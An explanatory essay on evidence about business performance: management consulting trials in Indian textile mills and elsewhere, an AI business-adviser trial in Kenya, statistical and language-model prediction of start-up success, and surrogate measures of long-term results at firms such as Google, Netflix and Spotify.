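That figure measures output relative to everything the plants used to produce it. Output itself rose by 9.4%, because the plants scrapped less cloth and their looms broke down less often. They also held less stock and needed fewer people to mend defective cloth. The economists estimated that each plant's annual profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000.

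Seventeen firms is a very small sample, so the 17% figure could be quite inaccurate. But the plants improved in the areas where the consultants had worked, and weekly production records provided far more data than 17 annual profit figures would have.

### Why the mills hadn't done this already

Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information was the main reason the firms hadn't tried these profitable practices before they received free consulting. An early draft, *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011), adds that many Indian firms at first didn't know that modern management practices existed or what they could achieve.

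Competition was too weak to force badly run mills to improve or close. Chinese imports faced tariffs of 50%, according to the policy brief *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, 2011). The best-run mills also had trouble taking over their competitors' business. The courts were so overloaded that owners had little hope of getting a manager prosecuted for stealing, so they trusted only relatives with important decisions, and the number of relatives limited how far a mill could expand.

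Telling managers what to do produced only about a third of the change in practices, though. The control plants also got a month of diagnosis and a list of what to change. They adopted an additional 12% of the 38 practices, compared with 35% at the plants that got four extra months of help.

The owners may have needed a reason to believe in the list of practices more than they needed the list itself. Many were sceptical, and the consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and inventory in one part of a factory. When those changes quickly brought improvements, the owners agreed to try bigger ones. Persuading them would have been much harder if the first results had taken two years.

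### What the mills still did in 2017

The economists went back nine years after the trial began. Here is roughly how many of the 38 practices the average plant used:

| Help the plant received | Before the trial | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and four months of help | 10 | 23 | 17 |
| Diagnosis only | 11 | 15 | 12 |

The plants with the full programme had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but had added a few others. They were still clearly ahead of the control plants, by about as much as in 2011.

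Every mill plant that received the full programme had improved by 2011, and every one slipped back afterwards, but they kept more of the improvement than the research team and the consultants had predicted. At one leading consulting firm, the common belief was that such changes last about three years. Some people think good management reinforces itself, because a firm that measures its problems keeps finding things to improve, while others expect firms to drop practices that outsiders brought in. The results from the mills don't fit either view well.

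New plant managers accounted for well over half of the practices that these plants dropped. Owners also dropped practices when they became too busy with other business or decided that a practice wasn't worth the effort. Ten or more plants adopted preventive maintenance, a system for getting rid of old stock, and the recording of defects by type, and none dropped them. The plants were much more likely to abandon wall charts and daily meetings about defects.

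The practices that lasted were closely tied to the quickest improvements in quality and inventory. They may have lasted because they were most valuable, or because their value was easiest to see. A daily meeting that prevents one serious problem a year could be worth keeping, but on most days it would look like a waste of time.

Practices spread readily inside a firm. Owners copied them to their plants outside the programme, and by 2017 those plants used about as many as the plants in it. But few practices spread between firms in the study, even though these were in the same industry and near the same city. At more than 100 other plants around Mumbai, practices did not change on average between 2008 and 2011.

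Bloom and colleagues couldn't afford to measure productivity in full again, so they counted looms per employee, because a worker can look after more looms when they break down less. From that they estimated that labour productivity was about 35% higher in the treated firms than in the others. This figure is rough. The treated firms had also gone on to hire more consultants with their own money, so some of the later gain may have come from that extra advice, although the trial probably made them want it.

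The estimate is close to a result from Italy that the same paper cites. In the 1950s, some Italian firms sent managers to the United States for training under the Marshall Plan. Compared with firms that applied but didn't go, they were about 15% more productive after one year and 31% after ten. The firms weren't chosen at random, so better firms may have been more likely to go.

### Smaller firms and cheaper help

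Five months of international consultants is far too expensive for most small firms. Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar ran a trial in Mexico with 432 small and medium firms, some of which got a year of help from local consultants. Productivity and return on assets rose in the firms that got help, and five years later they employed about 50% more people than the others.

Leonardo Iacovone, William Maloney and David McKenzie compared two kinds of consulting for Colombian makers of car parts. Some firms had a consultant to themselves, while others shared one in a small group at about a third of the cost. Both raised the share of good management practices that firms used by 8 to 10 percentage points. The firms in groups grew afterwards, but the effects on the other firms were smaller and could have been due to chance. So more expensive help isn't always better. Firms in a group may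 have learned from each other as well as from the consultant.

Most training for small businesses is much lighter than this, often a course of a week or two. McKenzie's 2021 review combined the trials and found that training raises profits and sales by about 5% to 10% on average. Many early trials had found no effect, and people had concluded that training doesn't work.

The early trials were mostly too small to detect modest gains in profit. If the standard deviation of small shops' profits equals their mean, a trial needs about 800 shops in each group for a 10% gain to reach two standard errors, and 3,200 for a 5% gain. Even a 5% gain is worthwhile if the course is cheap.

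| Help | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five months of consultants on site | Large Indian textile firms | Productivity up 17% in a year |
| A year of local consulting | Small and medium Mexican firms | About 50% more employees after five years |
| Shared consulting in small groups | Colombian makers of car parts | Good practices up 8 to 10 points, and firms grew |
| Short courses | Mostly very small businesses | Profits and sales up 5% to 10% |

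These results are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things and larger firms may have more to gain from better organisation. A one-person food stall, for example, has no staff to set targets for and little stock to track. Very light support seems to help least. Business lessons by mobile phone in India and the Philippines slightly improved owners' practices but had no measurable effect on sales or profits. Bloom and colleagues also cite two studies in which small firms gradually abandoned what consultants had taught them within three years.

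### An AI adviser in Kenya

An AI model can give advice at almost no cost per firm and answer questions about the owner's own business. In 2023, researchers tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could send questions over WhatsApp to OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. He estimated that the assistant, once built, cost a few dollars per person.

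Otis, Clarke and colleagues found in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* that an AI assistant had no clear average effect on business owners' revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did almost 10% worse with the assistant, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%.

Both groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account of the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or advertise. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories.

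Generic advice, such as cutting prices, can be expensive. Suppose a shopkeeper buys a drink for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price to 90, her profit on each drink falls by half, and she has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. A shop with few competitors nearby is unlikely to double its sales that way.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. Owners were randomly assigned the assistant, but they chose which advice to follow, so those who cut prices may already have been in trouble for some other reason. Each half of each group also had only about 160 owners, so the exact size of both effects is uncertain.

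The researchers followed the businesses for only about two and a half months. Advertising costs money at once and may bring in customers later, so some of the losses could have shrunk with time. Some of the gains could also have come from novelty and faded later. The trial shows that advice from an AI can improve or worsen a business's results within a few months, but not how the businesses did afterwards.

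GPT-4 is also very old by AI standards. A current model might ask more about the business before answering and warn an owner against a price cut she couldn't afford. That would help most if weaker owners were held back by poor advice. If they were instead choosing badly among good and bad suggestions, a better model would help only to the extent that it made fewer bad ones.

### Newer trials of AI in business

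Giving founders examples instead of an adviser had a larger effect in one trial. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) worked with 515 fast-growing start-ups and told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

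*The Mapping Problem*, Thinking Aides' commentary on the paper, says that both groups got the same $25,000 support package. If so, the founders had the tools but, like the mill owners in India, didn't know what other firms were doing. In this case, examples were enough to change what they did. Founders of fast-growing start-ups may be more willing than most owners to act on an example.

The revenue figure may not reflect what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top 10% of firms. Suppose nine start-ups earn $10,000 each and a tenth earns $100,000. If only the tenth's revenue rose, to $271,000, average revenue across the ten would be 1.9 times as high. The trial also can't yet show how the start-ups will do over several years.

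As in Kenya, the strongest firms seem to have gained most. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found in surveys in six developing countries that firms with better-than-median management practices were 17% more likely to use AI. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with AI adding most to firms that are already well run. If that is right, AI may widen the gap between good and bad firms before narrowing it.

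Some developers are trying to help weaker owners by following up after giving advice. MAIA's *AI business coaching*, the website of a WhatsApp coaching service, argues that owners mostly know what to do but don't do it. The service's AI suggests one step a week, supplies materials such as price calculations and signs, and asks soon afterwards what happened. This is closer to the four extra months in the Indian mills than to a question-and-answer service.

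The evidence for the service is still limited. Among 102 Colombian coffee farmers who used it, the share with a registered business rose from 2% to 17%, and 55% said they had made changes it recommended. But there was no comparison group, so a government registration drive, for example, could have caused the rise.

A trial in Uganda should provide more evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes giving 166 of 332 entrepreneurs an AI mentor for a year, starting in November 2025, and comparing their practices, sales and profits with those of the other 166. The trial is due to finish at the end of 2027. A year is long enough for some delayed effects to appear, but with 166 owners in each group, the trial could easily fail to detect a 10% gain.

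### Rules for operations and choices about strategy

Almost all of the 38 practices concern running an existing mill. When Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, they also asked about seven marketing practices, such as attending trade shows and regularly analysing markets, products and prices. The treated firms used more of these practices, although the consultants hadn't taught them. But a firm can review its prices regularly and still not know what to charge.

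Written rules suit operations because mills have similar problems. A broken loom reduces output at any mill, and recording breakdowns is useful even if every other mill does it too. The value of a strategy, however, often depends on how many other firms choose it. Suppose a new market offers $12 million a year in profit, before the $2 million a year that each firm must spend to serve it. A firm that enters alone earns $10 million a year, but if eight firms follow the same advice and share the market equally, each loses $500,000 a year.

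Strategic choices are also much harder to test. A researcher can randomly decide which mills get help with maintenance, but few owners would let their market be chosen at random. Without such trials, researchers must compare firms that chose for themselves. Raynor and Ahmed's search for what made companies exceptional produced two very general rules. The courses that taught Italian and British founders to test their ideas partly avoid this problem because they teach a method for checking a choice and leave the choice to the founder.

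One of the treated Indian firms was closing when the economists came back. Its owner had died without a close male relative to take over. None of the 38 practices would have helped his widow decide whether to sell the mill, which she did because Mumbai had grown around it and the land was worth more as housing.

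## Predicting which startups will succeed from early signals

An investor who backs a start-up today may wait eight years to find out whether that was wise. But the outcomes of millions of older start-ups are already known, and investors can use a statistical model to look for early signs that the successful ones shared. If those signs still predict success, an investor can score a new start-up on the day its founders register it.

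### From registration papers to a prediction

To build such a model, researchers collect facts available at the start, such as the founders' careers, the sector, the registration papers or the text of the pitch. They choose what counts as success, for example a stock market listing. A computer finds the combination of facts that best matches the known results. They then test the model on companies it hasn't seen, ideally ones from later years, since an investor can only use it on new companies.

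Guzman and Stern (2016), in *The State of American Entrepreneurship*, used records of almost 28 million companies from 32 US states. They counted a company as a success if it went public or sold for a substantial price within six years. Only 0.07% of the companies registered between 1988 and 2008 met this definition.

Companies registered in Delaware were about 24 times as likely to succeed as others, and companies with a patent or patent application in their first year were about 90 times as likely. Companies named after a founder were 70% less likely to succeed. Outside investors often prefer Delaware law, so founders who pay roughly $1,000 a year to be registered there probably hope to attract them. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that registering in Delaware makes a company grow.

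The 1% of companies with the highest scores included 36% of all the successes, but the average company in that group had only a 2.4% chance of success.

Guzman and Stern tested the model on randomly chosen companies from the same years as its training data, which is easier than predicting the success of companies founded later. By their estimates, a company with a given score was between two and three times as likely to succeed if it started in 1995 as in 2007. A model trained on companies from the 1990s would therefore have greatly overestimated the chances of those founded in the next decade.

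### Five times better than chance, and usually wrong

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 start-ups succeed. A model picks 50 of the 1,000, and five of those succeed. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeed, is 10%, which is five times the 2% expected from picking at random. But 45 of its 50 picks fail, and it misses 15 of the 20 successes, so its recall, the share of successes that it picks, is 25%.

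A 10% hit rate could be very profitable, because one big success can pay for many failures. The trouble is confirming it. Suppose an investor wants to know whether a model's true hit rate is 10% and not 5%, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of investments needed is:

n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150

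At ten investments a year, making 150 takes 15 years, and the last ones need about eight more years to show results. If the 5% is estimated from a competitor's results, each side needs about 340 investments. Researchers therefore mostly test their models on historical data.

### What counts as success

A model trained to predict start-up success can learn to rely on different early signals depending on how its builders define success. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago venture capital firm that considered 8,815 start-ups between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored 366 of them on team, market, product and prospects for a sale or further funding, and invested in 114.

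The team score was the best predictor of whether a start-up would raise at least $1 million in venture capital, but it didn't predict which ones would raise more than $10 million. Market and product scores predicted that better. A model trained to predict whether a start-up raises its first $1 million would therefore learn to favor strong teams, and might be little help in identifying the start-ups that go on to raise more than $10 million.

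Money raised is also an imperfect stand-in for profit. One company the firm backed raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had put in. A model trained on funds raised would classify that company as a failure.

Success is also much easier to predict under some definitions than others. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which proposes an AI system for evaluating start-ups, lists a study that reached 80% precision at predicting five-year survival and another that reached 57% at predicting a sale, a stock market listing or a second large funding round. Far more start-ups survive than sell or go public, so the first model isn't necessarily better.

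### A business plan competition in Nigeria

Even survival can be hard to predict. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed more than 2,000 entrants to a Nigerian competition that attracted almost 24,000 applications in 2011. Winners received grants averaging nearly $50,000. Judges who knew local business spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan.

Here is how well different methods predicted which of the non-winners would have a business three years later:

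| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that everyone will have one | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | 58.8% or lower |
| Machine learning with 566 facts about each entrant | 60.2% to 66.2% |
| Short lists of facts chosen by economists | 63.9% to 67.1% |
| A 12-question test of abstract reasoning | 67.1% |

The test group had only about 210 firms, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the complicated models clearly had no large advantage over a short puzzle test.

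McKenzie and Sansone also looked for the most successful tenth of firms. The judges' top picks included 13% to 16% of them, compared with 10% for random picks. The top picks of most models included about 20%.

The firms in this study had all passed an earlier screening, so judges and models may be better at rejecting hopeless applications than at choosing among decent ones. On the other hand, the models learned from entrants to the same competition in the same year, so they would probably predict less well in another country or a later year.

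### Mistakes that investors could have avoided

Some of the mistakes professional investors make in choosing start-ups also look predictable. The economist Diag Davenport examined more than 16,000 start-ups that had received over $9 billion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), about half of the investments had a lower predicted return than easily available alternatives. LeCompte explains in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* that the model behind these predictions was trained on data from 2009 to 2013 and tested on data from 2014 to 2016. Putting the money for the worst investments into an index of large US companies instead would have raised investors' total return by about 10 percentage points, or more than $900 million.

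This test needs results only for start-ups that investors chose, which avoids one common problem. But Jang and Kaplan object that the database, PitchBook, describes companies as they are now, not as they looked when investors decided. If a company's success made its entry more detailed, the model may have used information that investors didn't have.

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, had better records. They used French government surveys of founders who had recently started a company, and tax files showing each company's later revenue whether or not it had raised venture capital. They trained a model on 84,583 companies started in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then used it to rank 37,353 companies started in 2010.

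Venture investors had backed about 120 companies in the 2010 group, so Lyonnet and Stern compared these with the model's top 120. On a logarithmic scale that counts failed companies as zero, revenue after five years averaged 6.05 for the model's top 120, 2.82 for the venture-backed companies and 2.43 for all new companies.

Lyonnet and Stern chose revenue as their measure of success because investors help to arrange acquisitions and stock market listings. A model trained on those outcomes would tend to find companies that resemble the ones investors already like. When Lyonnet and Stern trained a model that way, its picks had no more acquisitions and listings than the investors' own.

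High revenue also doesn't make a company a good venture investment. A wholesaler can reach it in five years with no chance of becoming 100 times more valuable. Lyonnet and Stern show that companies with high revenue tend to sell for more, but their evidence comes only from companies that were acquired or went public. Their estimates of investment returns also rest on assumed prices. I find the comparison more convincing as evidence that investors overlook good companies than as an estimate of how much money they lose.

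The French investors also seemed to rely too much on who the founder was. Graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as their startups' chances of a sale or listing justified. The figure was two times for founders in Paris and 1.4 times for men.

### Language models as start-up pickers

A language model can read a founder's career history and make a prediction without any special training. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 9,000 founders, using only information from before each founder started their latest company. A founder counted as successful if that company went public or was sold at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. About 1.9% of start-ups get that far, so the researchers included extra successful founders to raise the rate in the dataset to 9%.

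They ranked the models by a score called F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.118 |

DeepSeek-V3 was right more than half the time, but it found only 24 of the 810 successful founders.

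Chen and colleagues concluded that several models beat human experts. GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the data, while the picks of leading venture capital firms succeed 2.9 times as often as the average start-up. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is better, because it picked only about 450 founders and the gap is only slightly more than one standard error. The test also leaves out companies that fit neither its definition of success nor its definition of failure, such as one that sold for $100 million. Chen and colleagues warn that the multiples may not hold at the real success rate, and that investors can't choose from every start-up.

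These models are old now. By September 2026, a system trained specifically for the task led VCBench's public ranking with a score of 0.366, according to *From Ideas to Actions* (2026).

A simpler method in *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) also did well, scoring 0.303 with 28 facts about each founder's jobs, education and earlier companies. Adding a language model's reading of the written profiles didn't help, because the profiles contained the same facts. Ihlamur concluded that little further improvement was possible with this data. The 0.366 score suggests some was, although the two scores come from different parts of the data.

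In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) tried to predict start-up funding from 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Only 0.78% of the launches led to a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. The best of 144 models scored 0.284 on the data used to choose it, which contained 53 successes, but only 0.097 on new data. With so many models and so few successes, the higher score was mostly luck. Three Gemini models, given only anonymous numbers about each launch, ranked the start-ups less accurately than a simple statistical model.

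A test with an unrealistically high share of successful companies can make a prediction system look much better than it is. *From Ideas to Actions* tested its system on 396 companies, of which 96 (24%) were successes. The system picked 62 of the successes and 37 other companies, so 63% of its picks succeeded. With the same error rates, only about 10% of its picks would succeed in a group where 2% of companies do.

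The VCBench paper names no funder. VCBench and PHBench aren't entirely separate efforts, because two researchers worked on both. An Amazon employee also worked on PHBench, independently of the company.

### When the model has already read the ending

A language model that judges a founder from 2012 may have been trained on news articles about what later happened to the company. This is called look-ahead leakage, because information from after the decision gets into the prediction. A model can then score very well on old start-ups without being useful for new ones.

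Models can identify some founders even when their names are hidden. When Chen and colleagues removed only the names, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% of a sample of successful founders, and DeepSeek-R1 without web access identified 17%. When they also removed the names of companies and universities, replaced dates with rough durations and grouped rare details together, the figures fell to 15% and 1.3%.

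The extra steps also lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o fell from 0.364 to 0.251, and OpenAI's o3 from 0.396 to 0.209. Losing useful facts may explain some of the drop, but Chen and colleagues suspect that leakage explains more.

Some leakage could remain even when a model can't name the founders. In small trials, successful founders were about three times as easy to identify as unsuccessful ones. A vaguely familiar career history is therefore a sign of success, and asking the model for a name wouldn't reveal that it had relied on that familiarity.

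Developers can tell a model to ignore later events, but the instruction can't erase what the model learned in training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) includes such an instruction in its basic prompt for a stock-trading agent, then tries further remedies. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) suggests testing for knowledge of later events with questions such as whether a company's investment spending rose or fell in a later quarter. A model trained on text about that period will tend to answer confidently, while one that wasn't should decline to guess.

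Ordinary databases also leak information about later outcomes. PHBench includes follower counts for each product's makers, but the researchers collected them in 2026, up to seven years after the launch. Some makers probably gained followers because their product succeeded.

The most reliable solution is to predict results that don't exist yet. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) does this with start-ups from Y Combinator, a programme that funds about 200 at a time and presents them to investors three months later. To avoid waiting years for results, it scores each start-up just before the presentation. Ranking the start-ups by their Google mentions from before the application deadline correctly identified 14 of the top 20. But only 11 of the 196 start-ups had published business results such as revenue, and the rest were scored on Google mentions, so the test largely shows that companies with a lot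 of attention in autumn still had it in spring.

### From a good prediction to a good investment

Even an accurate model may not make money for an investor. To do so, it needs to be right about start-ups that other investors have rejected, and the results of those start-ups are often missing. Jang and Kaplan used PitchBook to track the start-ups that the Chicago firm rejected. Of those it had studied closely before turning them down, 15% raised at least $10 million, compared with 32% of those it backed. The gap could mean that the firm chose well, or that its money and contacts helped. Jang and Kaplan think the first explanation is better, because the firm gave little practical help and many of the rejected start-ups found other investors.

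Investors' effect on a start-up's success can be large, though. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) found that companies with venture capital were 400 times as likely as others to go public or sell for a substantial price. Among companies that had looked alike at registration, the ratio fell to at most six. Even that may overstate the investors' effect, because they also choose companies using information about founders that isn't in the records. A model trained on sales and listings will attribute some of the effect of investors' help to the start-up itself, so an investor who can't offer the same help should expect fewer successes than the model predicts.

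The best start-ups may also turn the investor down for a more famous firm, and some companies never look for venture capital. Lyonnet and Stern partly dealt with this by limiting the model to companies in the same industries and places as the venture-backed ones, and then to founders with similar ambitions and financial difficulties, which reduced the model's advantage but didn't eliminate it.

Founders may change their behaviour once they know which signs investors look for. Guzman and Stern doubt that a founder with no plans to grow would pay for Delaware registration every year, but $1,000 would be cheap if it led to a meeting with investors. Competition can also weaken a sign, since investors who use similar models will bid for the same start-ups. Bissoto (2024) found evidence that some investors already use machine learning, which may have made start-up results less predictable in recent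 years.

Results from funds that use such models are scarce. Most venture capitalists are reluctant to try them, partly because they trust their own impression of a founder, according to Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*. A 2023 study by Bonelli, cited by Lyonnet and Stern, found that data-driven venture firms were better at avoiding failures but less likely to pick the biggest winners.

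A fund that uses a model to avoid 20 failures may well end up poorer if the model also makes it miss one enormous success. Lyonnet and Stern roughly estimate that dropping the least promising tenth of venture-backed companies would raise investors' average return multiple by 9%, while investing only in the most promising 1% of all new companies would raise it by almost 200%.

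## Training software on early stand-ins for long-term business results

A company that uses early signals to choose its actions needs to know whether changing a signal changes the long-term result, whereas an investor who scores start-ups needs only a good prediction. For example, customers who log in often in their first week may tend to stay for years. If the company then sends everyone a daily reminder to log in, logins will rise, but customers may not stay any longer.

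A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a long-term result. Online platforms have the most experience with surrogates, because they can test changes on millions of users and check some of their predictions a few months later.

### Turning early measurements into one estimate

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one estimate of the long-term result. They need old records that contain both, and a new experiment in which only the early measurements have arrived. The old records give the surrogate index:

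μ(s, x) = average Y among people in the old records with S = s and X = x

Here Y is the long-term result, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what the company knew about each person beforehand. The company calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment and compares the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ with the new action − average μ without it

Suppose a software company tests a new tutorial to see how it affects revenue over two years. In the company's old records, each extra weekly login in the first month went with $40 more revenue, and each colleague a customer invited went with $100 more. If the tutorial raises weekly logins by 0.5 and invitations by 0.2 on average, an index based on these figures gives an estimated effect of 0.5 × $40 + 0.2 × $100 = $40 per customer. A reinforcement learning system could use the index as its reward and get a score after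 one month instead of 24.

The estimate is right only if three conditions hold. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The tutorial must affect long-term revenue only through the early measurements, so that customers with the same logins and invitations have the same expected revenue whether or not they saw it. And the relationship between those measurements and revenue must be the same now as it was in the old records. Random assignment doesn't ensure the second or third condition, and the company can't test either until long-term results arrive.

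Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 people for nine years, and the programme had raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over that time. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. They then compared it with simply averaging the effect so far:

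| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was close to the nine-year result. The simple average was almost twice as high because the programme's effect later faded, and the average took more than six years to come reasonably close.

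The result is impressive, but nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, and after one quarter the index was badly wrong. The method also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the first six quarters might not capture the whole effect, the same data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies. That should work for job training, which governments have tested many times, but a company entering a new country has no such library.

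### When a harmful change looks good

Suppose an online shop uses clicks to predict sales because 5% of the people who clicked on its old adverts went on to buy. It shows a plain advert to 10,000 people, of whom 200 click and 10 buy. It shows a misleading advert to another 10,000, of whom 600 click, so it predicts 30 purchases. Only six people buy, because most of those who clicked just wanted to find out what the headline meant. Software rewarded for clicks would switch to the misleading advert and cut sales by 40%.

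Athey and colleagues also use clickbait as an example, and suggest adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the shop's website. This would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked only because of the headline leave quickly.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer quality checks, including those that push down clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A system that learned from one-month activity would have removed the checks.

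Hidden causes that affect both the early measure and the long-term result can also mislead a system. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily both this month and next year, so a system trained on old records would overestimate how much an extra hour of use now adds to later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a company could, as a result, raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method meant to account for such hidden causes.

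Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often an effect changes direction between the short and long term, and most thought it was rare. They suspected that published examples make reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals are more interesting to write about. But they named three exceptions, which are discouraging for anyone who wants to train a system to set prices: changes to the quality of content, games that charge players too aggressively, and pricing. They also admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce.

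### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well surrogates worked for decisions about Netflix's recommendations. The 200 tests compared 1,098 versions. For each version, they used the first 14 days of a measurement to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction would have led Netflix to the same decision as the actual result.

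The two methods agreed about 95% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the versions had no clear effect even after two months. A team that called every result unclear would have matched the two-month results about 79% of the time.

The figures for successful changes are more useful. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the two-week estimate, 79% had a clearly positive effect at two months, and none had a clearly negative one. But the estimate identified only 65% of the successes. Zhang and colleagues argued that Netflix could make up for this by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of nine.

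Two months is short, though, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The newspaper's trial of automatic renewal would have passed a two-month check, but its result reversed within the year.

In a longer test at another newspaper, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which subscribers should get discounts, with the goal of increasing revenue over 18 months. (*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, by Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), identifies the newspaper as the Boston Globe.) After the first month of data, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing subscribers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice. This is good evidence that a well-built index can improve on an obvious early measure, even for a decision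 about price. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that the test comparing decisions based on the index with those based on the true result had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

### Adverts that teach people to ignore adverts

Suppose a search engine shows 20% more adverts and its revenue rises by 20% in the first week. Over the next few months, users learn that the adverts are rarely useful and click on each one 25% less often. Revenue is then 10% lower than before the change (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

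Google's search team measured this kind of learning, which it calls ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that an ordinary long experiment wasn't enough because the number of adverts also affects clicks directly. That direct effect changes with the season and with every system update, and these changes are large enough to hide the slower change in users' habits. So after showing two groups different adverts for several months, Google showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned.

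That design gives an answer only at the end. To track learning as it happened, Google also showed the new adverts to a different random set of users each day. These users had no time to get used to the adverts, so comparing them with the long-term group showed how far that group's habits had changed by then.

*Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind this account, found that blindness to adverts depended on the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages they led to. Google can measure quality at once, so it used quality as a surrogate for later clicking. In 2011, Google changed its advertising auction to take account of this. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

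Each data point for Google's model took a study of about three months, so Google had only a handful of examples to train it on, despite having one of the world's richest collections of data. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore used simple models that people could understand. Three months may be too short elsewhere. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

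More recent software adjusts the number of adverts automatically. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, began with a randomized experiment at an Android app store, where extra adverts can raise revenue but push down the apps people were looking for. Their system then served 22.3 million users and 77.6 million searches, and they report that it balanced revenue and conversions better than fixed numbers of adverts did. But conversions are a short-term result, so balancing them against revenue wouldn't necessarily prevent users from slowly learning to ignore the adverts.

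### Recommendations that look weeks ahead

Spotify used to recommend the podcast that a listener was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues changed the goal to podcasts that people would keep listening to. Their system gives each unfamiliar podcast a score:

score = chance of listening now × (1 + expected days of listening over the next 60 days)

Suppose one podcast has a 10% chance of a first listen, and people who try it come back on two more days on average. Another has a 6% chance, but its listeners come back on nine more days on average. The first scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 expected days of listening and the second scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the system recommends the second, although fewer people will try it.

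To estimate how often people will come back to a podcast, the system learns from listeners who discovered it more than 60 days ago, so it doesn't have to wait 60 days after every new recommendation. This is a value estimate, like those used in reinforcement learning to credit earlier actions for later results, but it covers only one podcast at a time. The effect of a single recommendation on a listener's total use of the app would be very hard to detect, like the effect of one unhealthy meal on a lifetime's health. Maystre and colleagues estimate that predicting only how often listeners return to the recommended podcast cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000.

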